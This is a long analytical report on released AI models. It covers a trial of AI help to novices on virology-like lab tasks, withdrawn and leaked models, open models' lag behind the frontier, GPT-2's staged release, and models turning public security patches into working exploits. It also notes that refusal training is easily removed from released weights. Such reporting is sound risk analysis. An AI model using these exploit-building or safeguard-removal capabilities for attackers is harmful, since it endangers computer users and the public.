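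All participants had a four-hour lesson in using language models, then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what result to aim for but not how to get it. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

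| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI models if they made no difference. Researchers usually want P below 0.05. The only figure in the table that meets this standard leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed more than four sessions.

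The main result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. It is compatible with AI models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

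Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, and found that AI models gave about a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage, but its results are quite compatible with a modest one.

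The experiment also left out some of the real difficulty, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

AI models had done much better on written tests. Virology experts developed and reviewed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts get 21.1% of the text-only questions right. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The novices in the trial could use o3 from the first day.

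In 2025 OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models might become at worst if someone tampered with them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports the study's results on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

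Zhang adds that OpenAI thought the release could introduce new biological risks. OpenAI still judged gpt-oss not substantially more dangerous than existing models, which is consistent with the similar scores. Most of the knowledge needed for this test, at least, was already available in open models.

Novices also gain more from AI models on tasks that involve no hands-on work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Their scores were still low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports scores of about 17% with models and 5% without, a raw ratio of about 3.4.

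### Why the results differ

One reason for the gap is that a written test of tacit knowledge can cover only what someone can put into words. An expert may be able to describe contaminated cells, but recognising them under a microscope takes practice. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the work done.

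Experts also write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells, so the problem wasn't simply that people used them too little.

A similar gap appears in medicine, in a task that requires no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. A lack of manual skill therefore can't fully explain the gap in biology.

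In some cases the AI models were wrong. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND published an analysis of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for the DNA task, but only 12 of them finished, so most appeared to have failed in the hands-on lab work.

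In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked what people had used in their last attempt. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Counting only those people, the success rate was 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21%. Choosing the materials was purely a computing problem, and the models often gave bad advice about it.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished. This is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, better advice could apparently have prevented a good deal of the failure that the original analysis attributed to a lack of manual skill.

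### Tests of newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit. However, this evidence comes from testing the models alone, and novices might still struggle to use better advice.

There is less evidence from people using newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which participants made plans but did no laboratory work. The trial found that Beam, a model from the company Reflection, gave no material advantage over an existing model, Kimi K3. Laboratory trials of more capable models were under way.

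The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported more worrying results from its own studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when using a language model. Success alone doesn't show how much the model contributed, since some people in the American trial succeeded with only the internet. But the institute also found that AI models were much more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, by up to 90% according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

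Deciding what to do next in a research project is harder than fixing a known procedure. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step, then compared the agents' choices with the laboratory's. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. The scoring treats the laboratory's choice as the right one, so some good alternatives may score poorly.

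Robots could replace some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA successfully. This removes one need for hands-on skill, but only for someone with access to the robot.

Trials with people have trouble keeping up with new model releases. METR puts the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million and notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. It proposes holding such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper written tests are still a good guide. METR warns that this plan doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back, since a trial might reveal a danger only after the release.

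An open-weight model may become more useful after its release, as people learn to ask better questions and developers build tools around it. A trial that shows no benefit in the first month may be out of date a year later, even though the weights haven't changed.

### Could the skill of building models be lost?

The teams that train frontier models also have tacit knowledge, and some of it would fade if they broke up. But the world would lose the skill only if every capable team stopped. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so some developers that release their weights can also produce near-frontier models.

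It's less clear how much of the underlying skill has spread. Epoch AI names talent and distillation as possible ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete. If the leaders closed, a company that had hired experienced researchers or learned from published papers would keep the skill it had gained, but one that depended on distilling a leader's models would have no new models to learn from. Either approach could produce a short lag behind the leaders, so a short lag is better evidence that capabilities spread than that many teams could advance the frontier by themselves.

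AI agents that do research make hands-on skill easier to preserve by moving some of it from people into software. The company inherent trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers without seeing the originals, using limited time and computing power. According to inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Faraday did this better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The work used 310 tasks from 100 papers about machine learning and its uses in science.

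Papers often leave out details, so reproducing one requires some of the judgment that usually comes from experience. Faraday has 27 billion weights, which at two bytes each would fill about 54 gigabytes, roughly a twentieth of the size of the top open models. It also relies on separate coding agents, so anyone preserving its skill would need to keep those too.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised AI tools for biology from limited information about them. The agents had training data and a fixed computing budget, but no internet access. They reproduced some of the tools fairly well but had limited success with a highly complex one.

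The agents showed signs of having memorised some of the published tools during training. If they did, the results are weaker evidence of whether they could rebuild something unfamiliar. But memorisation would still help to prevent loss, because a model that has memorised a tool's design holds another copy of it.

Language models may also be able to write down what experts can't explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers had models describe how skilled tutors respond to students' mistakes, then gave the descriptions to novice tutors. Tutoring is easy to describe this way because a transcript captures most of what the tutor does. AI research may be fairly easy too, since much of it leaves a record in code, messages and experiment logs. Nuclear weapons designers left a far less complete record of their judgment.

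If governments stopped all frontier training for thirty years, many of today's researchers would retire, and their successors would have no practice with the largest training runs. Anyone restarting would still have published papers, surviving code and any research agents that people had kept. The agents would probably speed up the restart, but it is hard to say by how much, because Faraday and the ReproBAIT agents worked with small computing budgets, and coordinating tens of thousands of chips may involve problems that such tests don't cover.

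### Which uses depend on skill that could fade

Many uses of AI need no physical work. Someone who wants a contract translated or a program searched for security flaws may need to check the answer, but doesn't need manual skill to use it. For these uses, the loss of skill matters only if people can no longer run the model.

In laboratory biology, a lack of skill limits what novices can do with a model, though people disagree about how much. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, distinguish basic technique from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They conclude that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard against misuse.

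In the novice trial, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than 7% of either group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so learning one technique quickly doesn't mean someone can soon do everything a project requires.

Even where the need for hands-on skill is a strong barrier, it won't necessarily grow stronger with time. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Universities would keep teaching laboratory work even if AI development stopped. A trained biologist in 2060 could still use advice from a 2026 model if the model still ran.

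Decay is a bigger obstacle for uses that need a rare skill, such as making Fogbank. If the few people who have the skill stop using it, a surviving AI model can help their successors only with what it learned from written records or can work out. Those records may leave out something crucial.

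## Records of released models: copies, use and lag behind the frontier

Developers have published the weights of language models since at least 2018. This record is shorter than those of shipyards or weapons laboratories, but it includes several attempts to withdraw a released model, data on what people download, and repeated measurements of how soon newer models catch up.

### Attempts to withdraw a model

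Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites and some pages disappeared, but unofficial copies were still on Hugging Face in 2025. By then the copies hardly mattered to Meta, because it had released a better successor, Llama 2, in July 2023 for almost anyone to download.

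Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted the model's page on Hugging Face in late August 2024 without saying why. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working. Volunteers uploaded an identical copy to a new address, as the licence allowed, and in 2025 people were downloading it more than a million times a month.

A quick withdrawal also failed to stop a model from spreading. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 and removed it within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already copied the weights and uploaded them again. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, kept offering the largest version long afterwards.

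Users have also organised to save banned models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

All of these models had many users or very determined ones, and most released models have neither. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) found that over 70% of models on Hugging Face had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. If the owner of an ordinary model deletes it, there may be no other copy. Nobody would hear about such a loss, so the famous cases are no guide to how often models disappear. They do show that a developer shouldn't expect to recall a popular model, even a day after releasing it.

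Surviving copies can also lose their original safeguards and licence restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of nearly two million models on Hugging Face and found that adapted versions often carried looser licences than the originals, in many cases against the original terms.

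### Whether people still use old models

ModernBERT, a new model for analysing text, was announced in December 2024 as a replacement for BERT, which Google had published in 2018. According to the announcement, BERT was still the second most downloaded model on Hugging Face, with more than 68 million downloads a month. BERT is small, cheap to run and good at a few jobs, such as sorting documents by topic, though it can't hold a conversation. Many companies built it into their software years ago and have had little reason to replace it.

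Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated test that downloads the model again every night adds about thirty downloads a month, even if nobody is using the model. The counts also miss people who still use a copy they saved in 2019. BERT's total is so large that it must reflect substantial real use, but the counts can't show whether that use is growing or shrinking.

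Users replace chat and coding models much faster. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that most groups of new OpenRouter customers stopped using a model within months, except those who adopted it when it was the first to do their job well. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later. Both models are closed, and five months is a short time, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens to open models over several years.

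Old open models can also stay in use because nobody can switch them off. When OpenAI shut off access to the original GPT-3 in January 2024, developers had to move products built on it to another model, but they could keep running products built on GPT-2, its open predecessor.

### Old models in harmful use

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest case of people preferring an old model for a harmful purpose. Version 2.0 came out in November 2022, a month after 1.5. The developers had filtered sexual images out of 2.0's training data, and many users complained and stayed with 1.5. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images.

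Thiel also found that the web images used to train the model included child sexual abuse material, with more than 1,000 images confirmed by outside experts. He recommended that websites stop distributing models built on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Runway deleted its page eight months later but never said whether this was the reason. By then, offenders had had almost two years to save a copy.

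It is hard to know how much of today's abuse material comes from this model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, notes that offenders can run image generators on their own computers, where no provider can detect what they make. Newer open models can produce more realistic pictures, and some offenders have probably moved to them.

People with large collections of add-ons have another reason to keep an old image generator. Add-ons are small files that adapt a model to a particular style or person, and those made for one generator usually don't work with a generator of a different design. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found almost 35,000 publicly available models and add-ons for making fake images of identifiable people, nearly all of them women. People had downloaded these files almost 15 million times since late 2022.

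### Software ageing

An intact model file can still stop working with newer versions of the programs that read it. In August 2023, llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, switched to a new file format and stopped supporting the old one. Anyone with an old file had to convert it, download a new one, or keep an old version of the program.

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run open models, has also dropped support for some old designs. One was Transformer-XL, an influential language model from 2019. According to the library's documentation, anyone who has trouble running it should install version 4.35, from late 2023. This works as long as the old version still runs on current machines, and each change in hardware or software makes running it a little harder.

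So far, these have been small obstacles. The instructions for converting files are public, and people convert popular models almost immediately. An unpopular model may stay unconverted until someone needs it enough to do the work. Seven years is also too short a time to show what happens when no machines of a certain kind are left.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

A release matters less once others can get the same capability elsewhere, so many researchers have measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

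In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long the best open models took to match the scores of the best closed models. The lag since January 2023 averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, but it varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about a month.

Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge this, it recalculated the index many times from random redraws of the test results. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the redraws. The average lag was four months.

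That rule is lenient, because an open model can lose in 94% of the redraws and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

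The increase in the lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI measured a different period in a different way, and the interval around the earlier estimate already included four months.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that one continuous trend is misleading because each generation of models needs its own tests. It divides the record into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. They took almost 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered to developers from March 2023, and 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the current era of AI agents, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2.

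They conclude that the time halves with each era. The downward trend is fairly clear, but three eras are a small sample, and 6 months is well over half of 8.5. They also admit that benchmarks miss something, since they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though an open model, Kimi K3, beat it on their combined score.

### The lag in cyber skills

Models with similar general scores can differ in particular skills, and governments worry especially about models that can break into computer systems. AISI tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

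The second test required the models to carry out a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

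AISI estimated that, overall, open models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It warned that this might not continue, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks without human help.

At first, open models didn't match that advance. In July, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the open model GLM-5.3 also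 had strong abilities of this kind. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but other researchers found a similar lag. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an Epoch AI index for cyber skills to place GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

Cyber skills don't seem unusual in this respect. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

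### Why the estimates differ

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on several kinds of test | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open models on cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to pass the first closed models for agents | 4.8 to 6 |
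| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

Some of the spread in lag estimates comes from the choice of open model. CAISI found the longest lag in the table, but it tested only one open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6, an open model released the same week, scored almost two points higher on Epoch AI's index, which is about a month and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. AISI's estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro range from five months to more than seven, depending on whether the model had to complete separate tasks or a long attack. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. An estimate based mainly on public tests will then understate the lag.

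Researchers also measure the lag differently. AISI counts the time from the release of a closed model to the release of a comparable open one. Epoch AI's May estimate averages the lag over every day, including the weeks spent waiting for a successor to the best open model. Epoch AI's method gives a longer lag for the same models and tests.

None of these methods counts the time a closed model exists before its release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5. With a six-month lag between releases, the capability could therefore have existed for ten months or more before the public could download it.

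Most recent estimates put the lag behind the frontier at four to eight months, which seems a reasonable range for leading open models in general. The lag is longer for models small enough to run on a home computer. These averages are also a poor guide to how long open models will take to match the next big advance, since someone has to copy it first.

### How soon a new open model overtakes an old one

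The lag behind closed models is the time before the public can download a capability. Once an open model is out, its effect depends more on how soon another open model matches it, and that happens quickly. On Epoch AI's scores, the top-scoring open model changed about ten times between January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and July 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared, or roughly once every two months. Some of the new leaders led by less than half a point, well within the margin of error, but K3 scored almost 18 points more than R1.

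Anyone who needs only an open model of similar general ability therefore has a much shorter wait for a substitute than the year or so in Commey's illustrative baseline. The wait can be far longer for a special purpose, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 found when its successor came out. The short wait depends on several companies continuing to publish their best weights. Most of the leading open models since R1 came from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so a change of policy in China could lengthen the wait.

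### What a frozen model loses

If a model matches the frontier at release and the frontier then gains 14 points a year, the model will be 28 points behind after two years. A model that started 8 points behind, like the average leading open model in early 2026, would be 36 points behind. Both models would still do the same work as at release, given the same input and settings.

LLaMA can still do everything it could when it leaked, but it has fallen further behind the newest models. Its largest version scores about 110 on Epoch AI's index. That was 16 points behind GPT-4 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By June 2026, it was 53 points behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.

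Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as it adds new results, so an unchanged model's score can move slightly. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, with the same weights, scored 139.6 in the October 2025 data and 142.0 in the September 2026 data.

How much the growing gap matters depends on the task. An old model becomes less useful for getting spam past filters as the filters improve. But it remains just as useful for tasks whose difficulty stays the same, such as making a fake nude image of a classmate, which does the same harm whether or not a better image generator exists.

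An older or weaker model may also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

### GPT-2 from 2019 to the present

GPT-2 has the longest and best-documented history of any model its developer considered too dangerous to release. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had learned from about eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in a similar style, far better than any earlier model.

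OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published only a small version with 124 million weights and described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others complained that they couldn't check its claims without the model. OpenAI conceded from the start that other groups could reproduce the work.

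It then released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to look for misuse before each step.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 0 |
| Early May | 355 million | About 80 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

On 22 August, 75 days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. They estimated that training it had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and said they released it partly because the work was so easy to repeat. For anyone satisfied with their version, OpenAI's caution delayed access by about six months instead of nine.

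When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey it cited, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the model's text about 95% of the time.

The harms OpenAI listed when it delayed GPT-2 were real possibilities, though people disagree about whether its fears were foolish, given that nothing terrible happened. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, which limited its value to a propagandist, but OpenAI could not have been certain of that in February. People now use much better models to write spam and fake news on a large scale. The delay did not prevent this and had little chance of doing so, because it applied to one model from one company.

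Reproducing GPT-2 has since become a hobby project. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he trained a model of the same size in 24 hours for $672, and in January 2026 he spent three hours and about $73 training a model that matched GPT-2's overall score on a set of standard tests. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, although the cheapest model has a different design and matches GPT-2 only in that overall score.

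The code that OpenAI published with GPT-2 became outdated much sooner than the weights. It relied on a part of TensorFlow that Google removed in version 2.0, on 30 September 2019, so it was already incompatible with the latest TensorFlow when the full model came out five weeks later. This prevented few people from using the model, because Hugging Face had rewritten the code for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, soon after GPT-2's first release. Most people have used that version ever since.

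GPT-2 is still popular for purposes that have little to do with the quality of its writing. The smallest version had millions of downloads a month in 2025. Teachers use it because it runs on a laptop, and programmers use it to check that their software works. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also favour it because it is small enough to examine closely and others have already mapped parts of it.

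Those researchers would lose the most if every copy disappeared. Anyone else could train a replacement for less than $100. But the replacement would have different weights, so no one could check years of published findings about particular parts of GPT-2 against the original model.

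## Security tests: do defences make released models harmless?

Better spam filters make an old model less useful to spammers. Some people hope that better defences will also make models less useful for breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. Computer security is the best field for testing this hope, because defenders can send a fix to millions of machines at once and researchers can measure whether it arrives in time.

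### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread instead of trying to contain them for ever. A government can monitor the most capable systems by tracking a few companies with enormous clusters of chips. But to keep a fixed ability out of circulation, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with enough land was a suspect because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

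Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Developers can extend it by delaying open releases, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting what the next models will be able to do. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of power and water systems, build the best models' skills into ordinary security products, and plan how an economy would recover from a major attack.

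Toner doesn't promise this will work. Progress may be too fast, several threats may arrive together, or someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, even after their buffer has run out.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a capability will spread and describes three points at which preparation can reduce the damage. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot the emails and require a second person to approve access to sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that buyers can't trust the stolen files (remedy).

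Societies have adapted to other dangers, though often slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. People have to agree there is a problem, institutions need money and staff, and some measures require countries to cooperate. An adaptation buffer of a few months is very short by comparison.

### Repairing Firefox with a head start

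The best evidence that defenders can use a buffer well comes from the web browser Firefox. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used an early version to find 271 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 150, released the same month.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One was 15 years old, and another found during the same effort was 20. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

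Not all of the 180 serious flaws would let an attacker take over a computer. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get through a browser's layers of protection, and Mozilla gives a high rating to anything that looks exploitable without checking whether an attack would work. Some of the layers also stopped the AI models. A few years earlier, after researchers reported several attacks of one type, Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block the whole type instead of repairing each flaw separately. Its records show that the AI models tried this type of attack many times and failed.

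Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is hopeful about defenders' prospects. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of an expert's time looking for it. If machines can cheaply find every flaw a human expert could, defenders can find those flaws too. Mozilla says it has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite."

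If that is right, a fixed model could become harmless to a fixed program once defenders have repaired every flaw the model can find. But developers add new code all the time, and Mozilla warns that code written with AI could become too complex for people to understand. Attackers could also get more out of old weights by using better software to direct the models and check their findings. Mozilla credits its own results partly to such software.

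Few projects have Mozilla's resources. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by then Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of those flaws (6%) were confirmed as patched.

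That count came less than two months after the project began, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws maintainers would eventually repair. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few had been patched and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details. Still, the blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that the hard part is now deploying the fixes, and the low count is consistent with that view.

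### The patch gap

A security fix protects users only once they install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. During this gap, the fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Firefox is especially exposed because its code is public, so anyone can see a fix before Mozilla releases it to users.

For a long time this mattered less, because turning a fix into a working attack took weeks of work by scarce experts. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, 16 of which took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

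Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI models shorten this. They gave six models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. The models had no internet access and didn't see the private reports describing the flaws. An attack counted only if it worked on the version before the fix and failed on the version after it.

Mythos Preview built working attacks for 8 of the 18 fixes. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla shipped the first of the two Firefox versions involved 18 days after the fix for that first attack became visible. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two working attacks.

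The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. The other models built none. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned one rated "unlikely" into a full attack.

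These results overstate the immediate danger in some ways. The Firefox test used one component without the browser's other protections, and the Windows attacks work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic also controlled access to Mythos Preview, so criminals couldn't simply download it.

Five months later, a test of an open-weight model removed two of these reservations. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against the complete Firefox browser. The model had only the information available when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to work. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Each attack cost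 about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A first attacker might face some of those costs, though later ones could reuse the same tools. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, all of which failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, and they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

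Mozilla had been searching Firefox for flaws with leading AI models since February, so it had used its head start about as well as any organisation could. The two results are compatible because Mozilla's repairs reduced the number of old flaws, while attackers keep getting new leads from the patch gap. A month with many repairs can even give them more leads for a while.

GLM-5.3's weights were also already public when Mozilla released all six versions that the model defeated, and it needed no further training to exploit the new fixes. A frozen model therefore keeps getting new material for attacks as long as developers publish fixes before users can install them.

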